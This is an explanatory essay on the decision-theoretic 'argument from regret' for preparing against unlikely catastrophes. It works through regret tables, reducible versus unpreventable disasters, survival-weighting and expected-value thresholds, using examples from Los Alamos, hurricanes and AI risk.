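# Hindsight regret and the decision whether to prepare for unlikely technological catastrophes

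## The decision and the argument from regret

People who fear an unlikely technological catastrophe, such as a nuclear war or a runaway reaction in a uranium plant, must decide whether to prepare before they know whether it will come. Preparing takes resources now and may prove unnecessary. A common way to decide is to imagine looking back later and ask which mistake would be more painful, having prepared for nothing or having met the catastrophe unprepared. This reasoning, called the argument from regret, usually favours preparing.

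In *Los Alamos From Below*, a talk he gave in 1975, the physicist Richard Feynman, who had worked on the atomic bomb, recalled sitting in a New York restaurant soon after the Second World War and working out how far the damage from a Hiroshima-sized bomb would reach. When he saw people building a bridge or a new road, he thought they were crazy, because it all seemed so useless. His pessimism was lasting, and Freeman Dyson, in *An educational road trip with Richard Feynman*, remembered him as cheerful but convinced that nuclear weapons would destroy the world sooner or later. Acting on that belief would have been a bad mistake. By the time of the talk the bridges had been "useless" for about thirty years, and Feynman was glad that other people had gone ahead with them.

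The opposite case also comes from Los Alamos. According to APS News' *May 21, 1946* (2014), the physicist Louis Slotin was an expert in an experiment that brought a plutonium core almost to criticality, the point at which a chain reaction sustains itself. He moved two half-spheres of beryllium closer together around the core and watched the neutrons multiply. Shims were supposed to keep the half-spheres apart, and leaving them in would have taken almost no effort, but Slotin liked to remove them and hold the gap open with the blade of a screwdriver. Enrico Fermi told him he would be "dead within a year" if he kept doing this. On May 21, 1946, the screwdriver slipped, the half-spheres closed, and Slotin received a burst of radiation that killed him nine days later.

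### Four outcomes

Feynman feared a catastrophe that has not happened, while Slotin dismissed one that did. In *The Hidden Asymmetry in Personal Preparedness*, Ulrik Horn (2025) sorts such cases by whether a person acts early or late and whether disaster follows. He illustrates the four possible outcomes with a wildfire whose first signs are ambiguous.

A family can leave at once, which means missing work and school, rearranging a custody hand-off, packing the valuables and paying for a hotel. If the wind turns and the fire stays away, the family has lost money and the neighbours hint that it overreacted. If the fire breaks through, the family has made the same sacrifices but got out while the roads were clear. The family can also stay, because disrupting everyone's week over a bit of smoke feels out of proportion. Staying looks sensible if nothing happens. But if the fire outruns the forecast,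 the order to evacuate comes when the smoke is already thick and traffic is crawling, on roads hot enough in places to soften tyres. Horn adds that the warning signs on that day looked almost the same as on the day when nothing happened.

He also gives historical cases. During the influenza pandemic of 1918, the town of Gunnison, Colorado, had almost no cases when it closed its schools and churches, barricaded the highways and quarantined people who arrived by train. In Joplin, Missouri, in May 2011, many residents heard the tornado sirens and waited for clearer confirmation. The tornado touched down seventeen minutes after the sirens and killed around 160 people. For early action with no disaster, Horn uses the "Year 2000 problem" (Y2K), the fear that computers storing years as two digits would fail when 1999 ended. Waiting when no disaster follows is very common. Most people did so during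 the nuclear crises, for example.

Horn attaches no probabilities to the four outcomes and does not claim that early action is usually right. He chose ordinary disasters because they were well documented, and it is only his best guess that the same pattern holds for a large nuclear exchange, a global pandemic or advanced AI. He is also concerned with when to act, while the question here is whether to prepare at all. The grid still applies, because acting too late and not preparing are nearly equivalent for this purpose.

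### Acts, states and two meanings of regret

Decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty, names the parts of this grid. An *act* is an option open to the decider, here leaving or staying. A *state* is one way the world may turn out that the decider can't control when choosing, here the fire coming or not coming. An act and a state together determine an outcome. The *probability* of a state is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how likely the state is, given what the decider knows at the time.

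To illustrate the other terms with invented figures, suppose the family counts the trouble of leaving as a loss of 2 and the harm of staying and being caught in the fire as a loss of 100.

| | Fire stays away | Fire comes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leave early | −2 (regret 2) | −2 (regret 0) |
| Stay | 0 (regret 0) | −100 (regret 98) |

The *expected value* of an act is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. If the chance of fire is 1 in 100, staying has an expected value of 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × (−100) = −1. The value of leaving is −2 whether or not the fire comes, so its expected value is also −2, and staying is slightly better. If the chance of fire is 1 in 20, staying has an expected value of −5, and the family should leave.

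*Regret* is how much worse an act does in a given state than the best available act would have done in that state. It is calculated separately for each column. In the right-hand column, the best act yields −2 and staying yields −100, so the regret of staying is 98. A loss that happens whichever act the decider chooses cancels out. When Hurricane Helene's storm surge flooded the barrier islands near Tampa in 2024, twelve people in the area died. ABC News' *Helene’s powerful storm surge killed 12 near Tampa* judged the property damage mostly unavoidable and the deaths avoidable, since forecasters had told the islanders two days earlier to leave. A flooded house is a real loss, but if it would have flooded whether or not its owner left, it adds nothing to the regret of having stayed.

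*Felt regret*, by contrast, is the painful emotion of wishing one had chosen otherwise, and only a living person can feel it. One of the dead was Aiden Bowles, a 71-year-old who had seen many evacuation warnings come and go, with the water never more than knee-high. He told his caregiver it would be fine and he was going to bed. By the measure, his regret is as large as regret can be, but he never felt any of it. Jo Ann Knobloch and her husband Karl chose not to evacuate their home in Fort Myers Beach before Hurricane Ian in 2022. The surge carried Karl away in front of her, and *Fort Myers Beach couple ripped apart during Ian* (Heaton and Montoya, 2022) reports that she deeply regrets the decision.

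The emotion can also be much stronger than the measured regret. GBH's *Lack of trust may be why some Floridians did not evacuate* (2022) describes how another Fort Myers woman, Halle B., stayed through Ian because she had been through earlier hurricanes. The water lifted her bed towards the ceiling and went down when she had only a foot of air left. Staying had put her life at risk, and although she survived, she still called herself "the stupidest woman".

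*Anticipated regret* is a forecast of such feelings, made at the time of choice. A person deciding has only this forecast to use, because regret itself is felt in *hindsight*, the view from after the event, when people know which state came about. *Foresight*, the view from before the event, includes only the acts, the possible states and some idea of their probabilities. Horn's family had the same foresight on both days. Feynman's gladness about the bridges is also a judgement from hindsight, because in 1946 neither he nor the builders knew which column of the table applied.

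### The argument, premise by premise

Put as strongly as plain words allow, the argument from regret runs like this:

1. The catastrophe has some real chance of coming, and nobody can tell beforehand whether it will.
2. If it does not come, preparing will have cost something modest, which the decider can get over.
3. If it comes and the decider has not prepared, the loss will be enormous and nothing will make it good.
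4. If it comes, preparing would have spared the decider much of that loss.
5. Someone who must risk one mistake or the other should risk the one that would leave less to regret.

Therefore the decider should prepare.

John F. Kennedy (1961) used the argument from regret to support fallout shelters. In *Urgent National Needs*, a speech to Congress, he asked for a national shelter programme in case of an irrational attack, a miscalculation or an accidental war. He called it "insurance which we could never forgive ourselves for foregoing in the event of catastrophe". He also said that no insurance is free, and that citizens and their communities would have to decide for themselves whether this one was worth the effort, time and money.

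That candour bears on premise 2, which looks safer than it is because people tend to picture small precautions when they hear "better safe than sorry". Horn reports that before Y2K, 16% of Americans in one survey planned to buy a generator or a wood stove, and most people could get over a purchase like that. But he also describes Paloma O'Riley, a project manager who turned down a contract extension in London, went home to the United States, organised preparedness groups and stored about six months of food for her family. Scott Olmsted, a software developer, set up a retreat in the desert with a mobile home and a well, and most of his non-technical friends thought him a little nuts. If the whole country had acted on Feynman's view, it would have gone thirty years without building bridges.

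Premise 5 is the step from the facts to the advice, and it leaves out how likely each mistake is. In the wildfire table, the regrets are 2 and 98 whether the chance of fire is 1 in 20 or 1 in 1,000,000, and premise 1 requires only "some real chance". So the argument can favor leaving even when staying has the higher expected value, as it does at 1 in 100. Decision theorists have turned premise 5 into formal rules, and there is a serious case for them, but the gap between the two regrets is not enough reason to accept the premise.

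If the worst outcome cannot be prevented or softened, premise 4 fails. This is easy to miss because premise 3 remains true: the loss is still enormous and horrible to imagine. But regret depends on a comparison between acts, and if every act ends in the same ruin, the unprepared person has done no worse than anyone else. If the fire would catch Horn's family on the road as surely as at home, the 98 in the table disappears. The argument therefore depends on whether the decider faces a *reducible catastrophe*, whose harm the decider's own preparation would lessen or avert, or an *unpreventable* one, which does the same harm whatever the decider does.

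In the same war, premise 4 may well hold for a family downwind of the target but is probably false for a family right beside it. Kennedy said that shelters could protect millions of people against fallout but could not guarantee protection from blast.

People also tend to assume premise 4 after the fact. Robert Wilson, a physicist at Los Alamos, once watched a colleague stack cubes of enriched uranium hydride beside a neutron counter that had stopped working. A few more cubes could have been lethal. Wilson complained angrily to Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, but had to leave the next day for the first bomb test and let the matter drop. The incident stayed on his conscience. According to APS News, he later believed that pressing the point might have saved both Slotin and Harry Daghlian, who had died after an accident with the same core in 1945. He may have been right about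 Daghlian. But Slotin kept using the screwdriver even after he had seen what happened to Daghlian and heard Fermi's warning, so a complaint from Wilson might not have stopped him.

### Preventing, lessening and hedging

"Preparing" covers several things that the argument from regret tends not to distinguish. One is *preventing* a disaster, as Feynman himself did during the war. The Army had assumed that the uranium plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, would never hold enough purified material for an explosion. It did not know that water slows neutrons and makes them far more effective, so a deadly reaction needs less than a hundredth as much uranium in solution. Feynman toured the plant, found boxes of uranium piled up on both sides of the same wall, and told the engineers to space the boxes out and put cadmium in the solutions to absorb neutrons. He believed the plant would have blown up if nobody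 had attended to the problem. The premises of the argument all look good in this case, because the fix was easy, the danger was real and the remedy worked.

*Lessening* the harm means accepting that the disaster may happen and arranging to suffer less from it. Evacuation does this, and so do fallout shelters. Kennedy said plainly that shelters could not deter an attack, and he relied on the threat of retaliation for that. After Slotin's death, Los Alamos ended hands-on experiments of this kind and had its staff operate the assemblies by remote control, so that they would be at a distance if a core still went critical.

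Prevention makes the grid of four outcomes harder to apply. A state is supposed to lie outside the decider's control, yet someone who prevents a disaster appears to choose the column. Defining the state as the underlying danger, and treating the damage as part of the outcome, avoids this problem. For the programmers who repaired the date fields before 2000, the state was "the faults are serious", and their repairs changed what followed from it. For a household storing tinned food, whether those repairs worked was part of the state. Horn adopts the household's point of view, so he can list Y2K under "no disaster" while granting that the repairs may have prevented one.

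In finance, *hedging* means taking a position that pays off if one's main bet goes wrong. For someone who expects a catastrophe, a hedge is anything that makes life go well if the catastrophe doesn't happen, such as savings, training or a new road. It does nothing about the disaster, and it doesn't need premise 4, because it has value only if the disaster doesn't happen. It guards against the opposite regret, that of having given up on the future and then having to live in it. For example, someone who shared Feynman's forecast in 1946 but still went to work on the bridge was hedging.

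## Laying out the outcomes when the worst cannot be prevented

Horn's grid has one column for disaster, which is enough for his wildfire example. Premise 4 of the argument from regret is that preparing would spare the decider much of the loss, and this can be true of some technological catastrophes but not others. A household that fears several such catastrophes needs two disaster columns, one for those where its own preparation would help and one for those where it wouldn't.

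Norman (2026), in *When Is It Worth Personally Preparing for AI Disasters?*, sorts the possible futures of artificial intelligence in much this way. Preparing has little point if life carries on roughly as normal or if AI kills everyone, and Norman thinks even the most luxurious bunker would be useless in the second case. Preparing could help in what he calls the "messy middle", where things go badly wrong but a prepared household could still come through much better than an unprepared one, as in an AI-enabled pandemic or a cyberattack on essential services.

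The table below shows a household's losses if it prepares and if it doesn't, using invented numbers. Smaller numbers are better, and preparing adds 1 to the loss whatever happens.

| | No catastrophe (90%) | Reducible catastrophe (4%) | Unpreventable catastrophe (6%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Do not prepare | 0 | 50 | 100 |
| Prepare | 1 | 21 | 101 |
| Change from preparing | +1 | −29 | +1 |

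In a reducible catastrophe, preparing cuts the harm from 50 to 20, and the cost of preparing adds 1, for a total of 21. In an unpreventable one, the harm stays at 100, and the same cost brings the household's total to 101.

Only the differences within a column matter to the choice, so the loss of 100 in the last column cancels, leaving only the cost of preparing, which is 1. The difference would still be 1 if the loss were 1,000,000. The size of the worst outcome therefore has no bearing on whether this household should prepare, even though fear of that outcome is usually what makes people think about preparing.

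Preparing wastes 1 both when nothing happens and when the world ends whatever the household does, so the two outcomes are equivalent for this choice. If the household raised its probability of the unpreventable catastrophe to 50% and lowered its probability of no catastrophe to 46%, leaving the reducible catastrophe at 4%, it would have exactly as much reason to prepare as before.

The 1 in the unpreventable column is a simplification. A household that gives up a holiday to pay for its supplies has missed the holiday even if the world ends the following year, but one that pays from savings it would not have touched for decades loses nothing if the world ends first. Counting the full 1 in every case therefore makes preparing look slightly worse than it is.

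The two disaster columns can be merged correctly by weighting each loss by its probability. Of the 10 chances in 100 of disaster, 4 are reducible and 6 are not, so the average loss in a disaster is 80 for an unprepared household and 69 for a prepared one, a saving of 11. People who treat all disasters as one seldom do this sum. They tend to picture the unpreventable catastrophe when they think about the loss and the reducible one when they think about the remedy, so preparing seems to have a 10% chance of saving most of the 100. An argument that emphasizes human extinction and then recommends storing tinned food probably contains this mistake.

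### Unpreventable by whom?

Whether a catastrophe can be prevented depends on who is deciding. One way to survive, according to Haggstrom's *How humanity could survive the AI crisis*, is to halt the race towards superintelligent AI and then put an effective moratorium in place. No household can impose a moratorium, so a disaster that only a moratorium would avert counts as unpreventable for a household. A group of powerful states may be able to reduce the risk of the same disaster. A firm that builds AI falls somewhere in between, since it can make its own systems safer but can do much less about a competitor's.

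With invented figures again, the same 10% chance of catastrophe might divide like this:

| Decider | No catastrophe | Reducible | Unpreventable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Household | 90% | 4% | 6% |
| AI firm | 90% | 6% | 4% |
| Group of states | 90% | 9% | 1% |

The losses would also differ, because states would give up far more under a moratorium than a family gives up by storing food. Someone who says "we could still stop this" may well be right about the states. But if he counts that chance as a reason for his own household to stock up, he is confusing the states' decision table with his household's.

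The division also depends on which options the decider is considering. A family living right beside a military target cannot reduce the danger from blast by building a shelter, but it could do so by moving away. If moving is an option, blast counts as a reducible danger, at a cost well above 1.

### When preparing changes the odds

So far, the household's choice has not affected whether a catastrophe comes. *Hedging and Survival-Weighted Planning* (2026), an essay on the internet forum LessWrong, distinguishes this kind of preparation from prevention with the example of a hike on a day that has a 10% chance of rain. Carrying an umbrella doesn't change the chance of rain during the hike, but moving the hike to another day does. The household's table works for measures like the umbrella, and preventive measures need a different table.

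Suppose a government can spend 1 on inspections that lower the chance of a reactor accident from 6% to 5%, and that an accident would cause a loss of 100. A table of the outcomes can give each option its own row, with its own probabilities.

| | No accident | Accident |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Do not inspect | 0 (94%) | 100 (6%) |
| Inspect | 1 (95%) | 101 (5%) |

These figures are correct, but they invite a bad inference. Anyone who compares the losses within each column, as was right for the household, will find that inspecting is worse by 1 in both columns and conclude that it is pointless. The comparison misses the whole benefit of inspecting, which is to make the accident column less likely. The cure is to define the columns by what would happen under *each* act:

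| | No accident either way (94%) | Accident only without inspection (1%) | Accident either way (5%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Do not inspect | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Inspect | 1 | 1 | 101 |

The government's choice no longer affects which column it is in, so the columns are proper states, and it is safe again to compare the options within each column. Inspecting makes the outcome better by 99 in one case out of 100 and worse by 1 in the others.

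This version takes more knowledge to fill in. A fall from 6% to 5% could mean that inspections prevent one accident in every hundred cases and cause none, or that they prevent three and cause two, perhaps because inspectors disturb working equipment. In the second case, the table would need a fourth column for accidents that happen only *with* inspection.

People who favour a precaution easily leave that column out. The household's table can have a similar gap if the "prepare" row includes only the purchase price and not the side effects of preparing. *Optimistic Assumptions, Longterm Planning, and Cope*, an essay about planning by people who work on AI safety, gives an example from their field: many of the experiments that help researchers study today's models also help to make AI more capable, which may bring the danger closer. Small side effects matter more than they seem to, because the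 household bears them in every column but benefits from preparing in only 4 cases out of 100. An overlooked harm of 1 therefore cancels a benefit of 25 in a reducible catastrophe.

### The fatalist's mistake

The bad inference about inspections has a long history. In *Bringing About the Past*, the philosopher Michael Dummett (1964) recalls an argument that was very popular in London during the bombing. When the siren sounds and someone sets off for the shelter, a fatalist tells him that he will either be killed by a bomb or not. If he will, his precautions will be ineffective, and if he won't, they are superfluous, so there is no point in taking them. People even applied the argument to single bombs, saying that each one either had a person's number on it or didn't.

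In *Fatalism and the Logic of Unconditionals*, Bledin considers a version in which the fatalist says that, whether or not the man is going to be killed, he is better off staying where he is than taking precautions. This is harder to answer because there is some truth in it in both cases. If he is going to die tonight, he might as well be warm in bed when it happens, and if he is going to live, he might as well get some sleep.

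But "killed" and "not killed" are outcomes, and the man's choice helps to determine which of them occurs. The fatalist uses a table like the first of the government's two and compares the choices within each column. Proper states would separate a bomb that kills him wherever he goes from a bomb that kills him only if he stays at home. The fatalist is right that the shelter is useless against the first bomb, but it would save him from the second.

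Someone who believes in fate can still accept all of this. According to the Blog of the APA's *David Foster Wallace and the Challenge of Fatalism* (2019), the ancients called the argument that fate makes precautions pointless the "idle argument". The Stoic philosopher Chrysippus replied that taking precautions may save you, and if it does, then you were fated to take them.

Few people who decline to prepare for a catastrophe would call themselves fatalists, but they often start from the reasonable thought that it *may* be unpreventable and end up treating it as though it certainly were. In the household's table, this moves the 4% into the unpreventable column. Preparing then loses 1 in every state and helps in none, so there is no reason to do it. An example of this thinking is the remark "if it happens, we're all dead anyway", which is true of only 6 in 10 disasters in the household's case.

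Readers can mistake a conditional forecast for an overall one. In the discussion beneath *Hedging and Survival-Weighted Planning*, a reader asks whether it is really more than 99% certain that AI will kill everyone soon. A commenter replies that this is roughly right *if* the AI company Anthropic begins recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, within the next year. But the commenter gives that condition only a 10 to 20% chance of being met, and finds the odds harder to estimate further into the future. Someone who remembered only the 99% would think the forecast was far gloomier than it was.

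### Planning for the worlds where a choice still matters

If the unpreventable catastrophe barely affects what the household should do, it seems natural to plan mainly for the other states. *Survival-weighting* does this by weighting outcomes according to how likely they are in the worlds where the decider is still around and the choice still makes a difference. *Hedging and Survival-Weighted Planning* recommends it even to people whose best guess is a disastrous AI race that they can't much affect, because there is still value to pursue in the worlds where that disaster does not happen.

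The essayist and a spouse applied this to their shares in AI companies. They reasoned that if they were alive to enjoy the money in 2040, OpenAI's shares would probably have become worthless one way or another, and they sold theirs in 2025. Suppose a share would be worth 20 in worlds where its owner survives and 500 in worlds where AI firms boom until a catastrophe kills her. An investor who ignored the catastrophe might pay several hundred for it. But the owner would not be alive in 2040 to spend the 500, so for her retirement the share is worth 20, and she should sell at any higher price.

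The conclusion depends on what the surviving worlds are like, which is debatable. A moratorium of the kind Haggstrom describes could ruin AI shares. But he also lists worlds in which making AI safe turns out to be much easier than expected, and in those the shares might do very well. Selling them was a good bet only if survival through a moratorium is much more likely than survival because safety was easy, or if survivors in the second case would be so rich that the money hardly mattered to them.

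The essayist also planted two avocado trees, sprouted from pits in early 2023. Avocado trees normally take about ten years to bear fruit, so planting these will have been useful only if someone is alive to eat the fruit. Planting them is a hedge in the sense of the previous section, like working on Feynman's bridges, and the essayist advises that "even doomers should plant some trees".

The overall chance of survival does affect how many trees to plant and, more generally, how much to put aside for the future. When the owner of the shares compares them with cash, she can ignore the worlds in which she dies, because both pay off later. But she has to count those worlds when she compares planting a tree with an afternoon of video games, because she enjoys the games in every world and the fruit only in those where she survives. A participant in the discussion reports that the Machine Intelligence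 Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the dangers of advanced AI, offers its staff no retirement plan.

Hedging also has limits, because a bet pays only if the other party is still there to pay it. Nobody can collect on a bet that the world will end. The essayist sees the same problem with betting on a default by the United States government, which would bring down the financial system and whoever had taken the other side. The remaining option is to keep food, gold and guns, which is closer to carrying an umbrella than to placing a bet.

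Survival-weighting can also point towards reducing a danger. The essayist once attended an event on biological risks because, although they made up only a few percentage points of the expected future, they looked possible to affect, unlike most of the rest. In the household example, they would belong in the 4% column. Affecting them turned out to be less plausible than the essayist had hoped, so the figure in that column may prove too high on closer examination.

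### The convenient world

People who give extra attention to the worlds where a plan could work can easily come to believe that they live in one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued at MIRI that advanced AI will probably kill everyone, warned against this in April 2022. He imagined someone who is told that their clever scheme for saving the world almost certainly won't work, and who answers that everyone should act as if it will, since otherwise they are all dead anyway.

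Yudkowsky's main objection was that someone who plans around a convenient assumption has stopped planning for the real world. In practice, nobody makes just one. Each unwelcome fact prompts another assumption, and the probability that all the assumptions are true soon becomes tiny. Such schemes also draw effort away from people who are working within the real odds, and are often harmful themselves. He expected that if humanity survived, it would be because people had kept facing a bad situation honestly and were ready for some unforeseen piece of luck.

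*We need breadth-first AI safety plans* (2026) counts eight conditions that Google's April 2025 AI safety plan depends on, and points out that the plan fails if any one of them fails. If each condition independently had a 70% chance of holding, all eight would hold about 6% of the time. Even at 90% each, the plan would fail more than half the time.

Informal evidence also suggests that people make this mistake. *Optimistic Assumptions, Longterm Planning, and Cope* describes an exercise in which three junior AI safety researchers played the puzzle game *Baba Is You*. Players normally learn its rules by moving things around, but each researcher had to write a complete plan for a level before touching anything. All three decided that the level looked impossible unless some doubtful assumption was true, then gave that assumption about a 70% chance of being true. When those assumptions proved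 false, they tried new ones, again mostly at 70%. They made nine such predictions in total, and all were wrong. If the stated odds had been right and the predictions independent, the chance of nine failures would have been well under 1 in 10,000.

A test of three people on a game full of deliberate traps can't establish how common the habit is. A later group, which included more experienced and more pessimistic people, did better. One member solved the level at the first attempt, and another failed but had given suitably low odds. The exercise is telling because the first three raised the assumption's probability because they needed it, and said aloud that they would not normally have thought it likely.

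Ladish (2022) defends something close to survival-weighting in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*. In the card game *Magic: The Gathering*, an "out" is a draw that would still let a losing player win. A good player who is far behind plans for an out even when it is improbable, without deluding himself about the odds. Ladish accepts Yudkowsky's warning and says that a person with no real outs should look for some instead of settling for the nearest thing to one.

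Several of Ladish's readers thought the comparison with cards was dangerous, because a card player knows what is left in the deck, while someone trying to avert a catastrophe knows only the outs he has thought of and may wreck others he hasn't noticed. A drastic plan can look rational to anyone who has tacitly assumed there is no other way. One commenter added that it is much easier to devise a plan that does great damage than one that solves the problem. Ladish called this a legitimate concern, though he thought people drawn to rash plans tended to be bad at carrying them out.

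The disagreement is partly about temperament, but the table suggests a workable rule. Survival-weighting is sound as long as the household keeps the original probabilities in mind. Preparing saves the household 29 in a reducible catastrophe, but the chance of such a catastrophe is only 4%. If the household planned for that case alone, it would give up as much as 30 for the same preparations, because they cut the harm from 50 to 20. A subtler error would be to raise the 4% to 8% because preparation helps in that case. Settling the probabilities before asking where preparation would help is a reasonable protection against both errors.

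### Which worlds preparation saves

People who want to prevent human extinction usually reason from the average value of the future. Trammell (2018) observes in *Which World Gets Saved* that the worlds a particular precaution would save may not be average ones, a difficulty that remains even when all the probabilities are estimated honestly.

His example concerns human psychology. Violence may go on declining until people live at peace for good, or some anger may always remain and keep breaking out in mass torture and world wars. An asteroid is as likely to strike a peaceful world as a violent one, so deflecting it saves a typical world. A nuclear war is much more likely in a violent world, so preventing one mostly saves violent worlds.

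A made-up example shows how much this could matter. Suppose 80% of possible worlds are peaceful, with a future worth 100, and 20% are violent, with a future worth −50. The average is 70, which is also the average value of a world saved from an asteroid. Suppose also that nuclear war would end 2% of the peaceful worlds and 40% of the violent ones. Out of every 1,000 worlds, it would end 16 peaceful and 80 violent ones. Five in six of the worlds saved by preventing the war would therefore be violent, and the average value of all the saved worlds would be −25. Someone who accepted these figures would deflect the asteroid but let the war happen.

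That conclusion is repugnant, and it depends almost entirely on the figures. Trammell wanted only to raise the general point, and allowed that one might value both kinds of world and merely rank one danger above another. One reader objected that many nuclear risks come from accidents, which are weak evidence of how violent people are, and Trammell agreed that this could narrow the gap between preventing nuclear war and deflecting asteroids. Another doubted that one leader's decision to start a war would reveal much about human nature in the long run, given how strongly situations shape behaviour. A third said he often used this kind of reasoning to compare projects but wasn't sure it had ever led him to a useful conclusion.

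Even so, learning that one has survived is evidence about what sort of world one is in, and the sale of the AI shares relied on this. The same point applies to the household on a smaller scale. If its stored food ever reduces its loss from 50 to 21, the shops will have been empty for some time, its neighbours may be hungry and its savings may buy very little. The estimate of 21 has to reflect life under those conditions.

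## Deciding by expected value

Weighting each loss in the household's table by its probability gives these expected losses:

- Not preparing: 0.90 × 0 + 0.04 × 50 + 0.06 × 100 = 8.0
- Preparing: 0.90 × 1 + 0.04 × 21 + 0.06 × 101 = 7.8

The household should therefore prepare, though only just. About three quarters of each total comes from the unpreventable catastrophe.

### The threshold

The household can get the same answer with less arithmetic, and without knowing the total risk. Let *p* be the probability of the reducible catastrophe and *q* the probability of the unpreventable one. Let *C* be the cost of preparing, which is 1, and *H* the harm that preparing averts in a reducible catastrophe, which is 50 − 20 = 30. The expected losses are then:

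- Not preparing: 50*p* + 100*q*
- Preparing: *C* + (50 − *H*)*p* + 100*q*

Subtracting the first line from the second cancels the term 100*q*, which appears in both, and leaves *C* − *Hp*. Preparing is better when this difference is negative, or when *p* is greater than *C*/*H*. For the household, *C*/*H* is 1/30, or about 3.3%. It estimates *p*, the probability of the reducible catastrophe, at 4%, so it should prepare.

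Weather forecasters have long used a rule of this kind. *Predictability and economic value*, a paper from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, traces it to Ångström in 1922 and gives the example of deciding whether to take precautions against icy roads. Palmer and Richardson write in *Decisions, decisions…!* that if the precaution costs a tenth of the loss it would prevent, the user should act whenever the forecast probability is above 0.1.

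In the forecasters' simple model, the precaution removes the whole loss. The household's preparations remove only 30 of the 50, so it should divide their cost by 30. Dividing by 50 would give a threshold of 2%, which is too low. A worse mistake would be to merge the two kinds of disaster, divide by 100, and compare the resulting 1% with the total risk of 10%, which would make a close decision look easy. If the supplies averted only 20 instead of 30, the threshold would rise to 5% and the household should not buy them.

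### The same total risk, the opposite advice

Suppose the household still puts the total risk at 10%, but now thinks only 2% is reducible and 8% is unpreventable. Its expected loss is then 9.0 if it does not prepare and 9.4 if it does, so it should not prepare. The table adds two neighbours who face the same losses but disagree sharply about the future.

| | Reducible | Unpreventable | Loss if unprepared | Loss if prepared | Better choice |
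| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Household, first estimate | 4% | 6% | 8.0 | 7.8 | Prepare |
| Household, second estimate | 2% | 8% | 9.0 | 9.4 | Do not prepare |
| Hopeful neighbour | 4% | 1% | 3.0 | 2.8 | Prepare |
| Gloomy neighbour | 2% | 58% | 59.0 | 59.4 | Do not prepare |

The neighbour who sees a 5% chance of catastrophe should stock up, while the one who sees a 60% chance shouldn't bother. People who argue about the overall chance of catastrophe may therefore be arguing about a number that doesn't affect whether either should prepare.

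The overall probability does matter to someone who can stop the danger altogether. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) imagines a benevolent planner who decides for all of society whether to develop transformative AI. In the baseline case, the technology would raise economic growth to 30% a year, and any extinction would happen immediately when AI took over. The planner should go ahead only if p(doom), informal shorthand for the probability that AI will cause human extinction, is below 0.28%. This threshold is no guide for a household, because the planner can eliminate the whole risk by refusing the technology and a household can't.

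### Accepting that the effort will probably be wasted

On the first estimate, the household's preparations will be wasted in 96 cases out of 100. Anyone who decides by expected value must be willing to make choices that will probably look pointless afterwards, and many people find this hard to accept.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls this "predictably losing" and defends it in *On expected utility, part 2*. He compares saving one life for certain with a 1% chance of saving a thousand. The gamble saves ten lives on average, but 99 times out of 100 it saves nobody. Carlsmith thinks the gamble is clearly better and gives three arguments for it.

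The first argument breaks the long shot into a series of ordinary gambles. Suppose someone is indifferent between saving a given number of people for certain and tossing a coin to save either twice as many or none. If they apply that judgement seven times in a row, saving one person for certain is worth the same to them as a chance of about 0.8% of saving 128. A 1% chance of saving a thousand is better on both counts, so they should prefer it to saving one person for certain. The argument still works for someone who insists on 2.6 times as many lives at each toss, since seven tosses would bring the number to about 800, but not for someone who insists on three times as many.

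In the second argument, an urn holds a hundred numbered balls, and drawing ball 1 saves all thousand people. Saving Bob, one of the thousand, is worth the same whether ball 1 or ball 2 saves him, because the two balls are equally likely to be drawn. Carlsmith moves Bob to ball 2, then moves other people one at a time until every ball saves ten. The gamble now saves ten people for certain, which is plainly better than saving one.

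The third argument is based on what the people in danger would want. If a thousand people are drowning, and the safe option gives each of them a 0.1% chance of rescue while the gamble gives each a 1% chance, they would all choose the gamble.

The urn argument also applies to the household. Preparing averts a loss of 30 on each of 4 balls out of 100, a total of 120, or an average of 1.2 per ball, against a cost of 1. But the household can average the benefit this way only if a unit of loss matters equally wherever it falls. That is easy to believe about lives, and Carlsmith admits that lives and urns are "easy mode". It is less obvious when comparing a missed holiday with hunger, so the household's figures must already reflect how much worse hunger is. The argument from the drowning people is less helpful here because it concerns a rescuer choosing for a crowd.

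One reader of the essay suggested that the reluctance may also come from doubt about the estimate. Someone who is 99.9% certain of saving a life must have very clear evidence, whereas an estimate of 1% could easily be wrong. If the true figure were 0.1%, the gamble would save one life on average, about the same as the near-certain option. This doubt gives no reason to reject a long shot whose odds are known.

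Carlsmith does not think a good decision makes up for a bad result. Someone who takes a long shot should keep trying to improve the odds, and if it fails, it is little comfort that success was always unlikely. The household's wasted money is also a real loss, even if spending it was right.

### When nobody knows the probabilities

The calculation needs a value for *p*, but perhaps nobody can supply one for a new technology. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished *risk*, where people can measure the probabilities, from *uncertainty*, where they can't. Many technological catastrophes seem to be cases of uncertainty. As Stefánsson notes in *Catastrophic Risk*, experts will often guess at the probability that AI causes human extinction, but they would readily agree that it is only a guess. It may be unwise to base a decision on the exact figure.

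Carlsmith replies that the decider can't avoid taking a position. He imagines someone who wants to go for a walk but has heard that deer are trampling gardens nearby. Staying home would save their garden, which they value as much as ten walks. By the threshold rule, they should stay if the probability of deer is above 10%. They may protest that there is no way to estimate that probability, but they must still either go or stay, and going amounts to treating it as below 10%. Similarly, a household that declines to prepare because "nobody can know" is acting as though *p* were below 3.3%.

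This is a good answer to people who think that refusing to estimate keeps them neutral. But the choice shows only which probabilities a consistent owner could be acting on. It isn't evidence about deer or about whether those probabilities are reasonable.

A rough range for *p* is often enough to decide. If the household is confident that *p* is between 5% and 20%, it should prepare, and if the range is 0.1% to 2%, it shouldn't. The household needs a narrower estimate only if the range includes values both above and below 3.3%.

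Governments have the same trouble. Farber (2022), in *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis*, argues that American regulators tend to give little attention to catastrophes they can't quantify. The federal guidance then in force, from 2003, told agencies to present a range of plausible scenarios in such cases, but it didn't explain how to construct the scenarios and gave little advice on how to use them.

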